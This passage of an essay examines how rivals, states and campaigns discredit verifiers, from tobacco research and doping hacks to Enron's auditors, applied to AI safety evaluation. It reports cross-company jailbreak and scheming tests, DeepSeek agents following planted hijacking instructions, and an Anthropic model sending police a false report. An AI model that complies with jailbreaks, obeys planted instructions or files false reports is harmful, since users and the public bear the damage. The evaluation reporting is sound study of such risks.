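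Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed in July 2026 that leading developers review each other's models before release. Companies would talk every few weeks and get a week or two of early access to each new model, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if one company reported a problem and another failed to deal with it. Musk argued that officials who don't build frontier AI will struggle to judge whether a model is ready.

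The proposal would suit xAI. Musk had conceded that Anthropic was ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. A company that is behind learns more from two weeks with the leader's model than the leader learns in return. Frontier Model Forum members share information about threats but not unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member. xAI also released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card, as Fortune (2025) reported, and gave no details of the internal tests it claimed to have run. Musk would also have to work with Sam Altman after fighting OpenAI in court, but he said they could set their differences aside "for the good of the world".

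Other developers preferred outside testers. A week before Musk's interview came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed third parties should test AI systems, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). An outside evaluator like METR can examine an unreleased model without using what it learns to build a competing one.

Rivals might also go easy on each other. Two companies that review each other's models several times a year can each overlook a fault and expect the same favour next time. They could also agree to delay releases, which might make the public safer but would reduce competition. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, and that the antitrust questions this raised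 were making many people suspicious of their motives.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, although in one test the gap closed once OpenAI corrected for errors by its automatic grader. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made up more facts. OpenAI's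 o3 and Sonnet 4 did best in tests of scheming.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in either company's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis. OpenAI agreed that the findings broadly matched its own priorities and noted that it had since released an improved model, GPT-5. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over terms of use. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests. Anthropic said that OpenAI would keep access for safety evaluations, but a developer can end a rival's testing by revoking its access.

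OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The conflict tests had also been developed by attacking OpenAI's models, so they may have missed weaknesses in the Claude models. This makes Claude's narrow win less impressive.

The later study by Lynch and colleagues has a similar problem. It involved no exchange with the other developers, and the researchers had refined one scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they say is too few to rank the models. If a model misbehaves in 5 of 20 runs, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. For 10 of 20, the range is 30 to 70 per cent. A rival could still use these results to rank the models in its marketing.

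### When to believe a rival's test

People usually discount criticism from a rival, but they should also give its praise extra weight. Suppose a customer thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A friendly tester would pass 95 per cent of safe models and 70 per cent of unsafe ones, while a rival would pass only 60 per cent of safe models and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. A pass from the friendly tester should raise the customer's confidence that the model is safe from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent, while a pass from the rival should raise it to about 92 per cent. A fail should lower it to about 14 per cent if it comes from the friendly tester, but only to about 30 per cent if it comes from the rival.

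| Tester | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 58% | 14% |
| Rival | 92% | 30% |

A customer learns far more from a pass when the evaluator is a rival rather than a friend, but should take a fail more seriously when it comes from a friend. By this reasoning, the most believable results of the 2025 exchange were Anthropic's high rating of o3 and OpenAI's report that Claude handled conflicting instructions best. However, the two companies were not purely rivals, because both wanted the exchange to show that developers could check each other. That gave them some reason to be polite.

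A failing grade from a rival is more believable if the rival publishes its method, runs the same test on its own models, and commits to publishing the results before it sees them. Without that commitment, a company could run 20 tests, report only the three its competitor failed, and mislead customers without saying anything false.

The US government's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek raises the same question, though the tester was not a company. In September 2025 the government's AI evaluator, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it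 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them as agents built on the American models. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35 per cent less to run at a similar level of performance.

CAISI's parent department had an obvious stake in the findings. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced them by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered models from only one Chinese company, so they provide no evidence about other foreign developers, such as Mistral.

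Some of CAISI's choices are also open to objection. It built some of its benchmarks privately with universities and other agencies, which makes those results hard for outsiders to repeat. Its cost comparison relies on one American model, and choosing a different one could have changed the result. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but its published findings include no matching test for American government narratives.

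The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and attack them, so an inflated figure would be easy to expose. In January 2025 the American technology company Cisco, which sells AI security products, had reported that DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek itself acknowledged that openly released models are easier to jailbreak, in a paper in *Nature* the same month as CAISI's report. Its interests were opposed to CAISI's, so its agreement is good evidence. A company choosing a model to read untrusted emails should take the security results seriously, even if it ignores Lutnick's conclusion.

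### What advertising law deters

In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor for false or misleading statements of fact in advertising. The company must show that the statement is likely to influence customers and to harm its business. A court can order the competitor to stop and can award damages or the competitor's profits from the advertisement. If the advertisement cites a test as proof, the company can win by showing that the test doesn't support the claim, without having to prove the opposite.

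A developer that advertised Lynch and colleagues' 20-run results as a safety ranking would therefore be taking a legal risk. But American courts give much more protection to opinion and to scientific conclusions on unsettled questions, and a remark to a journalist may not count as advertising. Mensch's charge of "negligence" would be hard to challenge under this law because he named no company and described no particular failure. Sharka named two companies and accused them of lying, which is closer to defamation. Under American law, however, well-known companies would probably have to prove that he knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it.

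European rules are stricter. A comparison with an identifiable competitor must be objective, concern verifiable features, and not denigrate the competitor. Authorities can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims. European law also defines advertising broadly enough that it might cover a chief executive promoting a product in an interview.

By Akerlof's argument, a careless developer can gain by discrediting AI safety tests in general, and American law offers the least protection against this strategy. A developer that falsely advertises that a competitor's model failed a specific test may have to defend that statement in court. If it tells customers that all AI safety tests are meaningless, it names no competitor and can call the statement an opinion, so a careful developer that loses business as a result will struggle to sue over it.

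## Political campaigns and states that attack verifiers

When a political decision depends on a technical finding, its opponents have a reason to attack the finding or whoever produced it. The tobacco industry made such attacks for about half a century. Lawsuits later forced it to release millions of internal documents, including plans it had meant to keep secret.

### Paying for contrary research

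Researchers had been linking smoking to lung cancer since 1939. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it, because they could then amplify sceptics and create controversy. Much of the research they funded was competent but had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. The companies could avoid regulation for longer if smokers and legislators thought the question was still open.

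*The science of spin* calls this manufactured doubt and finds it in other industries too, including asbestos and opioids. It is harder to spot than an outright lie because it stays close to the truth.

The cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds helped design and run the 16 Cities Study of secondhand smoke, hoping to forestall limits on smoking at work. The researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that did not. Suppose smoke levels were 10 units where people could smoke and 1 unit where they couldn't, and that two thirds of employees worked in the cleaner places. The average would be 4. The industry could quote that average, although a regulator deciding whether to restrict smoking needs to know the level where smoking is allowed. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* presents the same data differently and finds significant exposure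 at work. It adds that none of the publications clearly disclosed how much Reynolds had been involved. An AI developer could make a bad safety result look better in a similar way, by averaging results for attacks that work with results for many that no attacker would bother to try.

The tobacco industry also attacked research it didn't control. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), spent ten years studying secondhand smoke and lung cancer in Europe. Philip Morris feared the results would lead to tighter restrictions there, and The Independent quotes a 1993 company memo that listed delaying the study among its aims. In *The Lancet* in 2000, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reported that Philip Morris had planned to spend $2 million on its campaign in one year and up to $4 million on research. IARC's study cost about $2 million over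 its ten years.

IARC estimated that exposure to second-hand smoke raised the risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent, but its study had too few participants for the result to be statistically significant, as California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO* explains. The margin of error ran from a 7 per cent decrease to a 44 per cent increase. An earlier analysis of 37 studies had put the increase at 24 per cent. By a rough calculation, IARC's result was about twice as likely if the true increase was 24 per cent as if there was none, which makes it weak evidence of harm. Two British newspapers reported that the WHO had suppressed the study because it showed no risk, and the tobacco industry seized on the story. The WHO and IARC issued press releases calling this "false and misleading", but the story continued to spread. British American Tobacco sent it to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette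 advertisements.

Tobacco companies delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992, according to Landman and Glantz (2009). Congressman Thomas Bliley helped them, and Philip Morris called its approach "sand in the gears". Glantz is not neutral, because he was among the scientists whose work the industry attacked, but anyone can check his account against the companies' own documents.

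Some of the industry's criticisms had merit. The agency had used a looser statistical standard than usual, and in 1998 a federal judge found that it had selected its evidence to suit its conclusion. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002 because the judge had no authority to review the report. Later, larger reviews confirmed the agency's conclusion that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, but its questionable method had given the industry grounds to attack it for years.

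*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 settlement dissolved the research committee's successor and two other industry bodies in the campaign, 44 years after the committee began, and that a 2006 verdict barred American tobacco companies from recreating them.

### Stealing medical records

In September 2016, hackers calling themselves Fancy Bears began publishing athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets and monitors the rules against doping in sport. Two months earlier, an investigator for the agency had reported that the Russian state ran a doping programme, and many Russian athletes had missed the Rio Olympics as a result.

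The hackers had used deceptive emails to get into an account created for the Games. They mainly published therapeutic use exemptions, which let athletes take banned substances for medical reasons. One belonged to American gymnast Simone Biles, who had permission to take medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The hackers presented her exemption as proof of cheating.

WADA confirmed the theft the same day and defended the athletes. Three weeks later it said that some of the published data did not match its own database. It did not publish a corrected set, which would have exposed the athletes' medical histories a second time. Readers therefore couldn't tell which records were inaccurate.

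In 2018 American prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the World Anti-Doping Agency and other organisations. Prosecutors said the group had stolen or published information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries and had corresponded with about 186 reporters to draw attention to it. Nobody measured how many people came to distrust drug testing as a result.

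The leak also revealed that the British cyclist Bradley Wiggins had received exemptions for a powerful steroid shortly before several major races, including the Tour de France he won in 2012. The public had good reason to discuss these exemptions. A committee of MPs concluded in 2018 that his team had used such drugs within the rules to improve performance, not just for medical need. Wiggins denied this.

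### Russia and the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks whether countries obey the treaty that bans these weapons. In April 2018 it was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and preparing to investigate a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria.

On 13 April the Dutch authorities caught four GRU officers beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hire car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The authorities expelled the men, and in October they made the case public. A laptop from the car had been in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference in 2016. Russia described the visit as routine.

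The day after the expulsions, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by NATO countries, in the Salisbury samples. His claim was based on a control sample, to which the OPCW had added a chemical related to BZ to check the laboratory's work. The OPCW explained this to its member states four days later. Few outsiders could have guessed the reason without that explanation. AI evaluators face a similar risk because they often stage temptations to see whether a model misbehaves, and a record of such a test could look like a real incident.

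Douma was harder to settle. The attack on 7 April 2018 killed dozens of people. Syria and Russia said rebels had staged it, and Russia brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to deny that a chemical attack had happened. The United States, Britain and France also had a stake in the finding, since they had bombed Syria in response before the inspectors reached the site. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. At that stage its job did not include deciding who was responsible.

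Two members of its staff disagreed, and their documents leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had been in Douma, judged that the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If so, rebels might have staged the scene. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped write an early draft, complained that managers had rewritten it to sound more certain. He said the samples contained only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which might have come from another source. He also said the final report left out that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms.

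The OPCW responded in February 2020 with an inquiry into the leak. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, had never formally belonged to the mission and had written his assessment without full information. Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". This response addressed the men's standing but did little to explain to outsiders why Henderson's calculations were wrong.

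A separate OPCW team gave a fuller answer in January 2023, reporting that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team had examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements, modelled how the gas spread, and simulated how the cylinders fell. It also considered whether the attack had been staged and found no concrete evidence that it had. Two years later, after Syria's government had fallen, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to deny the attack.

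The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's account, though Russia and some of the dissenters' supporters rejected the 2023 report. Henderson and Whelan seem to have been sincere, but the OPCW kept the disagreement internal until it leaked, which made it easier for others to exploit. An AI evaluator could publish a colleague's dissent next to the main finding, as courts do with dissenting opinions, and add a technical reply.

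The United States, like Russia, has put pressure on the OPCW. In 2002 it led a vote to remove the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, who believed the US government feared that inspections in Iraq would weaken its case for war. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

### Paid messengers and false identities

In May 2021 Fazze, which described itself as a London marketing agency, offered to pay several French and German YouTubers to say that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine had killed about three times as many people, proportionally, as AstraZeneca's. The YouTubers were to present this as their own opinion and not mention a sponsor. The figure came from a comparison of raw death counts, which did not show that either vaccine had caused the deaths.

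Léo Grasset, a French science presenter, published the offer instead. Facebook traced the campaign to Fazze's operations in Russia and that August removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts. The Instagram accounts together had about 24,000 followers, and most of the posts got little reaction. A few influencers elsewhere, including one in Brazil with millions of followers, had repeated the claims and then deleted them. Facebook did not identify the client. The campaign failed mostly because the people it tried to hire had reputations to protect and checked who was paying.

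The American military ran a larger campaign against Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine, from 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters revealed in June 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine and were therefore forbidden to Muslims. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products.

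In a Brazilian trial, Sinovac's vaccine prevented only about half of symptomatic infections, far fewer than the best Western vaccines did in their trials. A critic could have pointed out this weakness openly. But Sinovac's was the first vaccine that most Filipinos could get, and the Philippine regulator and the WHO both authorised it. The regulator and the WHO couldn't answer the campaign properly because they didn't know who was behind it.

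The effect on vaccination is unknown. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated 2.1 million people, against a target of 70 million for the year, but vaccines were scarce and many Filipinos had distrusted them since a scandal over a dengue vaccine in 2017. After the Reuters report, three years after the campaign ended, the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness and had made missteps.

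### False claims about certified voting machines

In American elections, accredited laboratories test many voting machines against federal standards, and states certify the equipment they use. After the 2020 presidential election, guests and presenters on Fox News claimed that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Georgia, which used Dominion's machines statewide, recounted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed that Biden had won there.

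Dominion sent Fox more than 3,600 messages correcting the claims, then sued for $1.6 billion in March 2021. Internal messages showed that Fox's executives and presenters had doubted the claims while worrying about losing viewers to more pro-Trump channels. The judge ruled before trial that it was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the disputed statements were true. Fox settled in April 2023 for $787.5 million and acknowledged the ruling.

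The settlement did not restore trust in the election. In a CNN poll that August, 69 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican said Biden had not won legitimately. Many had reasons unrelated to voting machines, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the accusations against Dominion. In 2025 a new owner bought the company and dropped the Dominion name.

Dominion's machines also had real security flaws. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, found several while working as an expert witness in an older lawsuit. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed them in 2022 and recommended fixes. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election, and Halderman had been careful not to claim that anyone had.

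Georgia could settle whether its count was right because the paper ballots did not depend on the software. AI evaluators rarely have a record that outsiders can check as easily, and a small nonprofit evaluator would struggle to pay for a lawsuit like Dominion's.

### Who gains politically from distrust of AI safety checks

When an evaluator reports that it found no dangerous capability in a new model but that the developer withheld some of the evidence, a campaigner who wants to stop AI development can argue that even sympathetic experts can't tell whether these systems are safe, while one who opposes regulation can argue that audits are expensive guesswork or that the evaluator is too close to the company, an accusation METR already faces. If the evaluator had instead found a serious danger, the campaigner against AI development would want everyone to trust it, and the campaigner against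 regulation would have even more reason to discredit it.

So far, the most prominent AI campaigners have mostly attacked developers rather than evaluators. One example is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on the eve of Anthropic's listing. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, which the company warns could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

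The Center for AI Safety's statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is open advocacy. The center put its name to the campaign, the signatories gave their names and jobs, and the text makes clear what they want. It has little in common with Fazze's campaign or the Pentagon's.

Some of its charges are also easy to check. CAIS points out that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic published the new policy, so readers can compare it with the old one, but publication also makes the statement's word "quietly" look unfair. Calling the company "reckless" is a judgement. The statement mentions no evaluation result, and most of the signatories have presumably never seen Anthropic's confidential evidence. The three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, lend the statement prestige, but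 their work gives them no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards.

The signatories want very different things. They include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI faster. PauseAI's leaders could object to "self-serving regulation" because Anthropic's preferred rules are too weak, and Verdon because rules might protect large companies from smaller rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had similarly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

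A few signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, runs another AI company, and CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. But most of the signatories are academics or campaigners with no obvious way to make money from Anthropic's troubles. They may gain attention, donations, or the policy they believe in.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he might benefit from demand for outside standards. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety"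 and had stayed true to its vision. The reply does not address the dropped commitment, which was the easiest charge to verify.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

A week before the listing, four nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on a California law against unfair competition and say the threat from AI has forced them to divert money from their other work. The companies did not immediately comment.

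In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs ask the court to believe what the companies say about danger and to reject only their claim that they can keep their systems under control, which is an unusual position in a discrediting campaign. On the danger, they write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Their evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face, which they say OpenAI did not discover until days later, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

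These incidents support the accusation that the companies' controls have failed, sometimes badly, but they don't by themselves prove that no reliable method of control exists. Some of the quotations are more than ten years old, from before the companies had built anything like their present systems. A judge would still have to decide whether the danger justifies stopping five companies while their competitors carry on, which can't be determined by safety evaluations.

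The plaintiffs ask for a court order rather than damages. They could gain publicity, and if they win, a court could make the companies pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. The people behind the suit and the statement also partly overlap. The founder of Irreplaceable and a former head of the Heat Initiative signed the statement, and groups with those names are among the plaintiffs. An insurer or customer should therefore not treat the two as entirely separate warnings.

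Two months earlier, other plaintiffs had accused AI companies of being too cautious. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, harming paying subscribers. A developer could strengthen this case by agreeing with its rivals to wait for better safety tests, or strengthen Public Citizen's by refusing to wait.

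### Undisclosed payments by an industry group

The best-documented hidden campaign in American AI politics has come from the industry's side. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation, and had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements in favour of federal rules instead of state ones, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported before its launch.

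In April 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. *The Influence Machine*, drawing on Taylor Lorenz's reporting in Wired, reports that the agency chose influencers with left-leaning audiences and gave them sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. Viewers would not have known who was paying for the videos.

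Build American AI's method resembles Fazze's, but it supplied a political argument that people could reasonably make in the open, whereas Fazze supplied a misleading statistic about vaccine deaths. None of the scripts described so far attacked AI evaluators, but a sponsor could easily use the same arrangement to spread a claim that safety tests are fake, and viewers would have just as much trouble finding out who had paid for it.

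Critics of the campaign have sometimes been imprecise about who funded it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names OpenAI as a funder. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna among the donors, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman's donation is an obvious conflict of interest, but it is not the same as a donation from OpenAI.

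Transformer also found that Build American AI presented a mailing list gathered mostly through paid advertisements as a grassroots movement. On the other side, Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor was Anthropic. Both groups have backers with a financial stake in the outcome.

### No known covert campaign against AI evaluators

As of early December 2026, no published investigation appears to have documented a covert operation by a state or political group against METR, Apollo, AISI or any other AI evaluator. Such operations can stay secret for years, as the Pentagon's did, so some may not have been discovered yet.

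The known cases closest to an attack on verifiers concern AI policy and AI companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. People using one group wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other group was linked to a network of fake social media accounts that were probably behind a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread far beyond its own accounts.

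The data-centre accounts probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Its staff pretended to be Americans and linked to real news stories about electricity prices. They also wrote internal reports on building believable Facebook personas and keeping backup accounts in case the platform removed any.

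OpenAI had good evidence, since it could read what the operators had typed into ChatGPT. But it also needs data centres and benefits if the public associates opposition to them with China. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, predicted that the findings would fuel Republican and pro-AI claims of foreign meddling. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up may have a valid complaint about data centres even if a Chinese contractor has repeated it. Likewise, a researcher's honest criticism of an AI evaluator may be valid even if a hostile state's fake accounts spread it.

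OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a more elaborate disguise. Accounts in the campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. A state could similarly set up a fake AI evaluator to publish alarming results about another country's models or reassuring ones about its own. Customers would need to check whether the named researchers existed and whether any developer had given them access.

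Attackers have already broken into one AI evaluator's account, apparently for money. In March 2026, somebody found a poorly secured application that a METR researcher had put online and stole a key for using public AI models. METR (2026) disclosed in August that the intruder had used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks before METR noticed. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it.

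A second group attacked METR in May, guessing passwords and trying to trick staff into giving them access. They were probably after money, and may have wanted to use unreleased models. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public website exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some confidential model outputs that should not have been in that database. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tested that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, separated them from its internal systems, and hired a security lead.

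METR's disclosure gives critics something to use against it, but the damage would have been much greater if METR had hidden the breach and an outsider had revealed it. If the May attackers had stolen the confidential outputs and published a misleading selection, METR would have been in much the same position as WADA in 2016. METR could have called the selection misleading, but it would probably have needed the developers' permission to publish the rest.

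## What happened when auditors failed

Some verifiers deserve to lose people's trust. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and EY approved Wirecard's. In 2026 an anonymous critic accused the auditors used by Delve, a software start-up, of signing security reports that Delve had written for them. The critics of Enron and Wirecard were right, and most of the available evidence supports the main accusation against Delve, although the accused companies or their defenders often pointed to the critics' motives.

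### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had audited Enron since 1985. It knew about many of the partnerships and accepted how Enron accounted for them. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating its profits by $586 million since 1997, and a few weeks later it filed for bankruptcy.

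Carl Bass, an Andersen partner in a group that advised its audit teams on difficult accounting questions, had disputed some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's audit. A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

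Outsiders found signs of trouble at Enron in public documents. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal questioned how Texas energy companies were booking profits they had not yet received. The short seller James Chanos read the article, studied Enron's filings and began shorting its shares that November. He shared his doubts with Bethany McLean of Fortune magazine, who asked in March 2001 how Enron actually made its money. Chanos profited greatly when the shares collapsed. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president who had not bet against the company, warned its chairman that it might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals".

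Andersen might have survived the bad audit if its Houston staff had not destroyed large quantities of Enron papers in autumn 2001, as federal regulators began to investigate. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, admitted the destruction on 10 January 2002. Prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice in March, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. Its four large rivals took over most of its clients and many of its staff, although they had played no part in exposing it.

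In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction, because the trial judge had let jurors convict the firm without finding that its staff knew they were doing wrong. The court did not consider whether Andersen had audited Enron properly. The ruling came too late to save the firm, which had only about 200 employees left. Many clients had left before the jury's verdict, since a company can't easily keep an auditor that may be about to lose its licence.

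Researchers disagree about how far the distrust spread. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) examined the share prices of Andersen's other clients over the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding. The shares fell by more than market-wide movements could account for, and those of the Houston office's clients fell furthest. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now thought less of Andersen's audits in general.

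Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, calculate from an earlier study's figures that 284 clients lost an average of $37.1 million each, or more than $10 billion in total. But they doubt that Andersen's reputation was the cause, because oil prices dropped sharply over the same days and Andersen had a different mix of industries among its clients than its rivals did. Suppose that energy shares fall by 5 per cent while other shares don't move. If energy companies make up 20 per cent of one auditor's clients and 8 per cent of its rivals', the first group's shares will fall by 1 per cent on average and the second group's by 0.4 per cent, even if nobody has lost faith in any auditor.

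Because Houston is the centre of the American oil business, this objection most weakens the Houston result, which had looked like the best evidence of contagion. Nelson and colleagues also looked at two other events in the Enron affair and found little sign of a reputation effect. Andersen's clients lost value again around the firm's indictment in March, but by then investors had a practical reason to worry, since those companies would soon need a new auditor.

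*Does the Business Press Inform Investors* (2020), a working paper covering many episodes, links bad press about any of the four remaining large audit firms to same-day falls in the shares of that firm's clients, and to more shareholder votes against keeping it as auditor. A single week's oil price can't explain that pattern, though some of the stories may also have contained bad news about the clients. Damage to an auditor's reputation probably does lower its clients' share prices, but the $10 billion figure is a poor guide to how much.

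Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the suspicion that fell on Andersen's former clients to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. More old frauds came to light at those companies, which were under extra scrutiny, than at similar companies with other auditors. From this they estimated that only about a third of frauds come out in ordinary times. Their result doesn't prove that Andersen was worse than its rivals, because the same scrutiny might have exposed just as much fraud among the rivals' clients. After an AI evaluator fails, people who relied on its other findings would be wise to have those findings rechecked, without assuming that they are wrong.

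A failed evaluator's former staff may still do good work elsewhere. Auditors who lived through Andersen's collapse became more sceptical in later work, according to research described in BYU Marriott's *BYU Study*. One of the researchers suggests that firms could simulate a failed audit so that their staff learn the same lesson without going through a real failure.

### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to earn much of its profit through partner companies in Asia and the Middle East. A trustee supposedly held the proceeds in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf. EY, which had audited Wirecard for about ten years, accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and the company as evidence that the money existed. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the cash, although auditors do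 this routinely.

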